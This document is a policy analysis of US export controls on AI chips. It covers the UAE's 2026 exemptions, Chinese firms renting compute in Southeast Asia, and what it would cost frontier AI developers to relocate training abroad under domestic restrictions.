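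The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set out the current chip rules for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026 (Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026)). The rules still require a license by default and exempt only certain buyers, although news reports often described the change as giving the whole country license-free access.

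| Buyer in the UAE | Needs a license for advanced AI chips? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies | No | State-owned companies and contractors do not qualify |
| G42 and Core42 | No, until April 2027 | Must "become U.S. companies" by then or reapply |
| Listed American companies and their subsidiaries | No | Includes Amazon, Apple and xAI |
| MGX | Yes | The bureau intends to review applications favorably |
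| Other companies | Yes | Can ask the bureau for approval |

The exemption applies only if both the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the approved list (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, 2026). Approval also does not override separate bans on dangerous uses and users. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), some Emirati companies had already set up physical security, cybersecurity and anti-diversion systems to meet the conditions of earlier American approvals.

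The rule does not define what it means for G42 to become an American company. G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to Hancock, and experts see such a sale as a way for G42 to keep its access to chips after the deadline. Mohammed Soliman of the consulting firm McLarty Associates thinks Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template for other Gulf states.

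### Could the Gulf become a haven from American rules?

A data center that needs American chips can't easily escape rules the American government is determined to enforce. If Congress limited large training runs, the Commerce Department could make compliance a condition of its chip approvals. It could act quickly, because the legal exemption that let it issue the July rule without public comment would also let it tighten the rule. OpenAI and Oracle would also still be American companies with most of their staff and assets in the United States.

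This power is strongest over chips that have not yet been shipped. Once a data center has its chips, Washington can block replacements or newer chips, but it can't easily take back those already installed. A finished cluster could therefore serve as a refuge for a few years, until its chips fell too far behind. The operator would lose future supplies, which would be a severe setback for a company that wants to stay at the frontier.

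Washington must also be willing to use its power. The current administration promotes AI exports and treats chips as a diplomatic reward. The July rule cites the UAE's help during Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the chip access as a reward for that help. If a future U.S. government restricted AI training at home but left the Gulf exemptions in place, it would itself make the Gulf a haven from those restrictions.

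State and local rules are different because they don't control chip exports. A developer could avoid a local moratorium by building in Abu Dhabi, but it could also build in another county without needing an exemption or going overseas. Local limits alone therefore give it little reason to choose the Gulf.

### The case against hosting AI in the Gulf

Critics worry that chips or computing will reach China or other American rivals. The UAE is the only member of its new export group outside the international agreements that coordinate export controls, according to *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (Reuters, in Gulf Times, 2026). The UAE is also a major shipping hub, and the July rule acknowledges that smuggling networks could exploit its transport links. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the security risks.

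The Commerce Department replies that the UAE has a good system of trade controls and that an American export control officer works there with local authorities. Inspectors can check whether servers are still in their building. It is harder to find out who is really using them, because a front company could rent computing power for a Chinese customer without moving any chips. Cloud providers are supposed to prevent this by checking their customers, so enforcement depends largely on how well they do it.

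Critics also have reason to doubt that the American administration will enforce its conditions firmly. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX, whose license applications the bureau promised to review favorably, had used a digital currency from a company affiliated with President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. That does not show the currency deal influenced the rule.

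Another objection is that the host government gains leverage over companies that depend on it. It controls the land and the electricity, and its funds own shares in the developers. Bloomberg reports that Gulf money has become so important to the industry that companies would find it hard to cut ties. A ruler could use that leverage to ask for better access to models or more favorable chip terms.

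For now, the UAE probably depends more on American companies than they do on it. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies and clear agreement with American rules, Gulf projects risk becoming expensive buildings with no servers. That could change if the campus reached its full 5 GW and American developers relied on it for everyday services.

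The third concern is public accountability. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The public did not know the campus's exact location until Iran's armed forces published a map of it. American data centers can be secretive too, but their developers often have to apply for permits and face public hearings, and sometimes a local vote. Residents near Abu Dhabi have no comparable way to stop a project.

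This matters more if the Gulf hosts frontier training as well as finished models. If Abu Dhabi's first 200 MW provides as much computing per megawatt as Epoch AI's figures imply for the DayOne campus in Johor, it would match about 250,000 H100 chips, enough to make a frontier training run there plausible. The developer would still answer to American authorities, but outsiders and local residents would have fewer ways to learn about problems at the site.

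### Iranian attacks and the cost of moving

After strikes on Iran began in February 2026, Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Satellite images in July showed damage at two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran said it had targeted them with missiles. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

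In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Two people told Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked during the war. So the American ties that gave the UAE access to chips also made its data centers more attractive targets.

Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the project. The first phase would continue at the original site with some added protection, while the rest would probably be spread across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. They were also planning air defenses. Blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling were likely too. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) says these measures have more in common with military engineering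 than with ordinary data centers. Nobody has published their cost or effect on the schedule, and G42 says work is progressing as planned.

By a rough calculation, the risk of attack could outweigh the savings from cheap electricity. A 1 GW cluster running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so power that costs 2 cents less per kilowatt-hour would save about $175 million a year. If attacks had a 1 percent chance each year of destroying the $30 billion cluster, the expected loss would be $300 million a year. A 0.6 percent chance would be enough to cancel the saving. Most attacks would do only partial damage, but a company would also lose revenue while its services were down.

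If the project is spread across several smaller sites, each one needs power lines, cooling and guards. Chips in different cities also exchange data more slowly than chips in one building, which is a greater problem for training than for serving users. A developer thinking of leaving the United States would have to weigh these problems and the danger from Iran against the cost of complying at home, though the danger from Iran would not affect a move to Norway or Japan.

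The attacks have not stopped investment so far. Khazna said in September that it had seen no slowdown in customer demand. Amazon still plans to provide up to 50 MW for a Saudi AI zone by 2028, and Microsoft said its Saudi data centers would open to customers in November 2026. Jacopo Piccelli, who advises data-center operators in the region, told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred, while some foreign investors were continuing as before and others were waiting to see what happens.

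## Do chip export controls push AI training into third countries?

The American chip rules that shaped the Gulf projects have also moved some AI training out of China. Chinese developers could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips for data centers at home, so several rented the same chips in Southeast Asia and Japan. American law mostly allowed this until November 2026. The Chinese example is the closest existing case of a government restriction moving the training of leading AI models to other countries.

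After the United States restricted chip exports, China lost computing and Malaysia and its neighbors gained it. The Chinese companies stayed in China. The rules covered chips but not their use, so a developer in Beijing could send a training job abroad without moving its staff or headquarters.

### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls a year later. Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a license to supply the foreign offices and subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, as the bureau confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the license requirement by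 buying the chips through a Malaysian subsidiary.

The bureau relaxed the controls somewhat in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews license applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. Licenses reportedly allow each Chinese customer at most 75,000 H200s, and Nvidia still can't sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026).

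Renting had no such limits. An operator in Malaysia or Japan could lawfully buy Blackwell chips, keep them in its own building and sell computing time to a Chinese customer. American rules focused on physical goods crossing borders, and a customer who submits jobs over a network receives none, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("The risk for Chinese companies using Southeast Asian computing is rising") in the magazine Caijing (2026). Companies on American blacklists were an exception. For other Chinese customers, renting was legal even if the data center was in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank.

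A data-center executive in Singapore told TechSpot that renting abroad was "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware legally.

### Which developers trained abroad

The Chinese technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train their latest language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie also reports that Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, signed a $1.2 billion contract in December 2025 to use 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips owned by a Japanese cloud company. Tencent is also due to use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia through Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, says that ByteDance is also an Nscale customer.

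Smaller developers also appear to depend on computing abroad. In July 2026 White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios said that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had trained its model on GB300 chips in Thailand. He described this as a way around the export controls, though Caijing notes that most remote renting was legal at the time. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. If their account is right, Moonshot does much of its development on computers abroad.

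The New York Times examined investment filings, trade records and industry data on 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. It found that companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them (Faisal, 2026, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*). American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with Chinese ties that build, supply or run data centers in the region. The count doesn't measure how much of the centers' computing is used to train AI models for Chinese firms.

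Few of the reports disclose how many chips a developer used for a particular model. Tencent's Japanese contract, for 15,000 chips, is among the largest with a published chip count, but American developers use far more for frontier training, in the hundreds of thousands. Some clusters are much larger than Tencent's, such as the one in Johor run by DayOne (equal to about 584,000 H100 chips), but published accounts don't show how DayOne's customers divide that computing between training and other work.

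### How large is the displacement?

Researchers measure computing in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. King added up reported deals and estimated that Chinese companies rent at least 670,000 H100-equivalents outside China. Her upper limit, 9 million, assumes that they rent every advanced chip on the commercial market. She thinks the true figure is probably near the low end but stresses that nobody knows it. Cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and as far as she knows they don't tell the American government either.

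Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated about 1 million. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also expected about 1 million by the end of 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* ("46 percent of China's AI computing depends on Nvidia chips").

The larger disagreement is about how much computing Chinese companies have at home. King writes that an extra million H100-equivalents would increase China's computing by at least 80 percent, which implies it has at most 1.25 million without them. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk tries to count every chip China has obtained by any route and reaches about 2.7 million, including rented Western computing. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing China's models need, gave 2.8 million, though its author warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

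| Source of the estimate | Rented abroad (millions of H100-equivalents) | Other Chinese computing (millions) | Rented computing compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, using ChinaTalk's rental figure | 1.0 | At most 1.25 | At least 80% |
| ChinaTalk, supply side | 1.0 | 1.7 | About 60% |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2026 | 1.0 | 3.6 | About 30% |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 on earlier trends | 2.8 | 6.0 | About 45% |

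The estimates differ partly because they use different dates and definitions. The Institute for Progress, for instance, includes smuggled chips in China's domestic total. Even by its estimate, Chinese developers rent almost a third as much AI computing abroad as they have at home. Its forecast for 2027, made before the American rules changed, showed rented computing growing faster than domestic computing.

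The displacement looks much smaller when measured in electric power. At the DayOne campus's ratio of chips to power, a million H100-equivalents would need about 800 MW. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has more than 24 GW of data centers, so the rented computing amounts to about 3 percent of China's capacity. Most of China's ordinary cloud computing and storage doesn't need restricted chips and can stay in the country.

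A leakage rate also requires an estimate of how much computing China lost at home because of the controls. King puts the computing that China owns at less than 5 percent of the American total. If Chinese companies would have owned 15 percent as much as American ones without the controls, the loss would be roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents on King's figures. Renting a million H100-equivalents abroad would make up for at most 40 percent of that loss. The 15 percent is only an illustration, and a lower figure would give a higher leakage rate.

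### Would they have gone abroad anyway?

Chinese companies had reasons besides the chip controls to use foreign data centers. Wen (2026) notes in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that Southeast Asia offers land, electricity and fast-growing digital markets. These also attracted American companies. ByteDance needs computers near TikTok's users outside China, and Faisal reports that Bridge Data Centres opened a site for it in Malaysia in 2022. The chip controls began that October, so ByteDance probably chose the site before they existed. By then, Singapore's limits on new data centers had also sent some demand to Johor, Malaysia.

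Data-center staff told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies train their models abroad, where they can use the best chips, and serve customers at home from domestic data centers. This pattern is known in Chinese as 外训内推 ("train outside, run inside"). Serving foreign users does not explain it, because training gains little from being near users. If foreign customers were the main reason for renting abroad, companies would train in China and run their finished models abroad.

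The chip controls therefore probably caused most of the overseas training but a smaller share of all Chinese computing in the region. The estimates of rented computing include training and other uses, so they overstate how much computing the controls displaced.

Nvidia's sales billed to Singapore are weaker evidence. They grew more than tenfold between 2023 and 2025, after the controls began, but demand for AI chips also soared worldwide in those years. Caijing also reports that more than 99 percent of the chips billed to Singapore went elsewhere, mainly through large cloud companies.

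### The American response before November 2026

In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to limit computing abroad by issuing the AI Diffusion Rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the rule as a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips. The rule also covered the weights, or learned numbers, of the most powerful closed AI models. Most countries could each import chips equivalent to about 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). A country could double its cap by aligning its own rules with American chip controls.

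DayOne's campus alone has almost 12 times the computing that the basic cap would have allowed in all of Malaysia. Approved American cloud companies could have built outside the cap, so computing in the region might still have grown, but with far less room for operators like DayOne. TechSpot says the rule would have treated renting restricted computing to Chinese customers as a violation, but the Carnegie Endowment says the rule took only limited steps against cloud access.

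In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but took a year and a half to restrict remote access. Data-center operators in Southeast Asia kept building, and Chinese customers signed five- to seven-year contracts for computing.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would treat access to a chip over a network like the export of a chip. This would give the Bureau of Industry and Security clear authority to require licenses for renting out chips remotely. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, having passed an earlier version in the previous Congress, but it was still before the Senate in August.

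The bureau's May 2026 guidance covered chip purchases but did not require data-center operators to stop using chips they already had, as Crowell & Moring explain in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centers to access chips they could not import. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule brings limits on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's main provisions.

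Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world now needs a license if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, counting connected data centers as one. Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia would be at least eight times that threshold. The rule exempts some systems that recommend products or videos, so part of ByteDance's work abroad may continue.

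The rule still regulates goods. It requires a license for chips that will provide computing time but does not directly ban the sale of that time. Data centers that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". This gives operators a strong reason to comply if they expect to buy more American chips, but a weaker one if they plan to run their existing machines until they wear out.

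The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. This affects operators in those countries even if they have no Chinese customers.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on renting abroad |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Never enforced; the bureau formally repealed most of it in November 2026 | Would have limited the chips available in most countries |
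| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January 2026, not by the Senate as of August | Would let the bureau require licenses for renting |
| Guidance of May 2026 | In force | None; it concerns purchases |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force, with 90 days for existing services | Requires a license for almost any lease large enough for advanced training |

### Where the work may go next

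A week before the rule took effect, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that some Chinese companies, expecting new limits, were contacting foreign data centers to reserve computing. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has since told investors that the rule will reduce the advanced computing available to Chinese companies and slow their next models. The Chinese developer Z.ai may have to delay its next flagship model until 2027, partly because of the rule. But the model was already late, and one source also blamed American companies' efforts to stop competitors from training on their models' answers.

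Some of the displaced work may return to China. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Domestic chips can't yet replace everything these companies rented, so Chinese developers will probably do less training for a time. More spending on domestic chips could help their makers improve them, which would weaken later American controls.

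The first losses in Southeast Asia have been in new investment. Nvidia told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). DAMAC, an Emirati company that has reportedly supplied computing to Alibaba, canceled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. Several listed data-center companies have lost more than half their market value since September.

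Existing data centers may get new customers. Asian operators have begun approaching American companies to replace Chinese demand, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November. If American developers take over the leases, computing in Southeast Asia may hardly shrink, even though Chinese developers train less there.

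## How easily could frontier AI development change countries?

Chinese developers could start training in Southeast Asia quickly because other companies had already built data centers there and filled them with American chips. An American developer that faced a ban on large training runs would have to replace far more computing. It could copy its models abroad within hours and might find enough foreign chips to rent for one large run, but rebuilding its main sites would take years. A requirement to test models and file reports would not come close to justifying the expense of rebuilding abroad, but a long ban might.

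### Frontier AI compared with Bitcoin mining

Miners left China within months, and frontier AI lacks most of the traits that let them.

| | Bitcoin mining | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Compact; miners shipped whole containers of them | Racks that can outweigh a pick-up truck, about 3,500 of them per gigawatt |
| Sites | Need little besides power and an internet connection | About $12 billion per gigawatt before any chips |
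| Time to restart abroad | Months, often in rented space | 1 to 3.6 years to build 1 GW |
| Staff | Few | Few to run a site, but hundreds of specialists to develop models |
| Chip supply | Owners sold used machines freely across borders | Mostly American designs, under export controls |
| Customers | None; the network pays the same everywhere | Mostly businesses, many of them American |
| Investors | Many small owners | Tens of billions of dollars from stock markets and large funds |
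| Visibility | Can fit in an apartment | Satellites show the large sites, but not who uses them |
| Home government | China wanted mining to end | The United States and China both want to lead |

A miner has no customers to lose by moving, but Anthropic gets about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses, and eight of the ten largest American companies pay for its models, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. It also needs more capital than investors in most countries could provide. It raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in New York in November 2026 (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). A developer could train abroad and keep its American customers and shareholders, but its home government would then still have power over it.

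Large AI sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI searches satellite images for outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, according to its *Methodology*. It estimates that the sites it has found hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing, though the share could be from 30 to 79 percent. But some Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside. Even at a site they know well, Epoch AI's researchers sometimes can't tell which company is using the chips, so an inspector would find a data center more easily than a forbidden training run inside it.

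Whether a government would let the work move abroad depends on why it made the rule. China restricted cryptocurrency mining to save electricity and limit financial risk, so it had no reason to stop miners from taking their machines abroad. A government that limited AI training because it thought the models were dangerous would want to prevent the move, since it would be little safer if the same training continued in Norway.

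The American government has shown that it can quickly restrict foreign access to AI models. After its June 2026 order against foreign users, Anthropic said it had to switch off two models for every customer to be sure of complying (Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026)). Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A similar order could stop a developer from sending its models to a new laboratory abroad.

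### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that a new AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Servers and networking account for $26 billion, and the land, building, cooling and grid connection account for the other $12 billion.

Other estimates are similar, but newer chips cost more. The brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt in late 2025 (*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, 2025). The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimated up to $47 billion per gigawatt for a site with Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). A one-gigawatt site would hold 3,557 of these racks at $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion for the racks alone.

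Electricity is a small part of the total cost. In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that a typical 1 GW American site costs $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of replacing chips and buildings as they age. At the model's electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and its assumed 71 percent use of capacity, the power bill is about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the total. Foxconn's chairman expects a power bill of $1.3 billion, a sixth of the value he expects the hardware to lose each year. The figure of over 80 percent for miners excludes the cost of their machines, so the contrast with AI is somewhat smaller than it looks.

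Moving to a country where electricity cost half as much would save the owner of this site about $300 million a year, less than 4 percent of its costs. AI developers that go abroad for power do so mainly because they can't get enough at home.

Building where construction is cheaper would not save much either. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400 MW data center, excluding chips, costs about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States. At those rates, building 1 GW in China would save $4 billion, roughly a tenth of the full cost of an American site with chips included.

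### Where the chips, developers and researchers are

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to customs records and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at about 5 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of all AI computing at the end of 2025. They also run data centers abroad, so a developer that rented chips in Ireland or Japan might still be renting from an American company.

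American and Chinese developers do nearly all the computing that goes into training frontier models, according to Poleg's calculations from Epoch AI's data. The Japanese bank MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), citing The Economist, reports that the two countries also lead in top AI researchers. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per person, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but both are small. A developer that opened a laboratory in Zurich could hire some good people locally but would have to bring most of its team from home.

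A developer that moves to another country still depends on the same chip suppliers. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips (Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*), and all but Huawei are American. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A single manufacturer in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, according to the AI Index.

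These numbers apply to an American developer, which would leave most of the world's chips behind if it moved abroad. A Chinese developer would be leaving a country that has only a minority of them.

### How fast each part can move

| What moves | Time needed | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hours | Export rules, security |
| Chips | Weeks to ship, then weeks or months to install | Licenses, finding a building with power |
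| Researchers | Months | Visas, families, offers from competitors |
| A 1 GW site | 1 to 3.6 years | Power, permits, equipment |

A model's weights are a large file. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer a 10-terabyte file in a little over two hours.

Most of the time it takes to move AI chips to another country is spent getting them running after they arrive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware began earning money about three months after delivery, and said later that year that the wait had fallen to weeks. These times assume a finished building with power. If the building has a roof but no finished interior, Epoch AI allows another 150 days to fit it out and install the racks.

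Chips also cross borders even when governments try to stop them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing. But data centers also need electrical substations, which can't be smuggled.

Researchers can move within months if they are willing, as the core staff of Manus did when the company went to Singapore. But American stem cell scientists mostly looked for ways to continue their work at home, and a developer that moved would lose some of its staff to competitors if they also preferred to stay. The developer might not need to move them, since engineers can run a data center in another country remotely, but only if the home government's rules allow it.

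Data center sites would be the slowest part to move. Companies took or expected to take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW at the American campuses in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is near the middle of this range, at about two years with a few thousand construction workers (Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*). Builders in Johor have finished smaller centers in eight to twelve months. These times exclude the search for land and power, which can take longer than construction.

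### Is it worth moving a 1 GW site?

Suppose an American developer trains its models at a 1 GW site and wants an equivalent site abroad. Building a completely new one would cost about $38 billion at American prices. The developer could still use the old site to run finished models for customers, which a ban on large training runs would not forbid.

The cheaper way is to put up a new building for $12 billion and ship the old servers to it. The servers would be idle for perhaps three months. By Epoch AI's method, $26 billion of servers costs about $6.2 billion a year in lost value and financing, so the idle time would cost about $1.6 billion. The total is around $14 billion, plus freight and insurance. Reusing the servers doesn't save time, because they can't leave until the new building is ready, and by then they will be one to three years older.

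A modest rule requires the developer to test its models for dangerous abilities and report the results. Say this costs $100 million a year in staff and computing. Testing might also delay each new model by a month. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or $5.6 billion a month. If each delay cost the company 5 percent of a month's revenue, and it released two major models a year, delays would cost another $560 million a year.

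The rule would then cost a total of $660 million a year, mostly through delays. Moving would cost $14 billion and take more than 20 years to pay for itself, several times as long as the servers will last. The developer would also save nothing by moving if the rule covered every model sold in the United States, wherever the developer trained it.

A ban on large training runs could cost a developer much more. Anthropic was briefly worth over $2 trillion on its first day of trading (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and much of that value depends on its models staying among the best. If a long ban destroyed a fifth of the $2 trillion, the loss would be $400 billion.

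| | Testing and reporting | Ban on large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed cost of staying | $660 million a year | $400 billion in company value |
| Cost of moving 1 GW | $14 billion or more | $14 billion to $38 billion |
| When moving pays | After more than 20 years | If it has at least a 10 percent chance of saving the lost value |

The last figure is $38 billion divided by $400 billion. It rises quickly if the developer needs more than one site. Epoch AI reports that outside forecasters expected Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Rebuilding 5 GW would cost $190 billion, so the move would need almost a 50% chance of success to be worthwhile. A cloud company would probably pay for construction at first, but the developer would repay it through rent.

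The assumed loss of $400 billion could be much too high. A national ban would also stop every American competitor from training better models at home, and Anthropic could keep selling the models it already had. It would lose business mainly to developers in China or other countries where training remained legal. A developer that expected Congress to lift the ban within two years would have no reason to start building abroad, though it might still rent computing there.

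Leaving would also mean breaking or renegotiating contracts. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's reading of its stock market filing. It rents most of its computing from Amazon and Google, so it could abandon a site without selling a building, but it would still owe the rent. It could waste less of that rent by continuing to use the sites to serve customers.

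### The first year after a ban

In the first year, a developer could train abroad only in data centers that already existed or were nearly finished. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. If 18 percent of them were outside the United States and China, that is about 2.9 million. The number has grown since, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year (Epoch AI's *AI chips*).

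One developer could probably find enough computing power abroad. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so a foreign lease of that size would take about a tenth of the 2.9 million.

DayOne's campus in Johor could in principle host a single large training run by itself. According to Epoch AI, it has about 40 percent as much computing power as Colossus 2, which is currently the world's largest AI data center and has 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Most foreign chips are in smaller groups, which makes them less useful for such a run.

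The whole American industry could not move to foreign chips at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had well over 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than all the capacity outside the United States and China. A national ban would make them all look for foreign chips in the same weeks. Rental prices had already risen by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, with no ban anywhere. Asian operators that lost Chinese customers after the November 2026 chip rule may have some spare capacity, but those customers rented only about a million H100-equivalents.

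Developers could avoid moving all their computing by exchanging tasks between countries. Many already answer foreign users' requests on foreign servers. After a ban, they could send those requests to their American data centers, where answering them would still be legal, and use the foreign servers for training. Those users would wait slightly longer for replies. Many Chinese companies already divide their work this way. American developers could begin within weeks wherever they had enough foreign chips in one place and their contracts allowed the change.

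A developer in this position would probably abandon its largest planned run. It could still train an existing model further, which usually takes less computing than training a new one, and run the smaller experiments that make up most of its research. How much a ban would slow it down in the first year therefore depends on whether the ban covers only the largest runs or this other work as well.

### What could make moving easier

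Splitting a training run across several sites would make scattered foreign capacity more useful. The chips in a run normally have to exchange results constantly, which is slow over long distances. Developers can reduce this traffic by letting each site work alone for longer before combining results. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves through trial and error, distant sites can generate the attempts and send back only the outcomes. If these methods worked well enough at the largest scale, a developer could replace one site of 500,000 H100-equivalents with ten rented sites of 50,000 each. Epoch AI is also most likely to miss smaller sites.

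Falling computing needs make it easier to move the development of older abilities, but not necessarily frontier development. The leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the DayOne campus now has nearly six times as many. But the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest sites it expects by 2028 are all in the United States, led by a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin of about 2.3 GW (Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026)). A ban on training above a fixed amount of computing would therefore become easier to escape each year, while a developer trying to stay at the frontier would find fewer large enough sites abroad. As computing needs fall, an agreement also has to cover more countries.

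If AI did more of the research, fewer people would have to move. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models help build their successors. If that succeeds, a small team with a copy of the weights and enough chips could continue much of a large laboratory's work in another country. The team would probably need more chips than if people did the research, because the AI doing the research would run on the same hardware as the models it was developing. The home government would also have more reason to guard the weights, because anyone who had them could use them to do much of the research staff's work.

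Governments that want to attract AI companies can offer money, as Saudi Arabia does, or legal certainty, as Austria offered Anthropic. A state that paid for the building would cover about a third of the cost of a 1 GW site. The developer would still wait years for the building unless the state had started construction before the ban.

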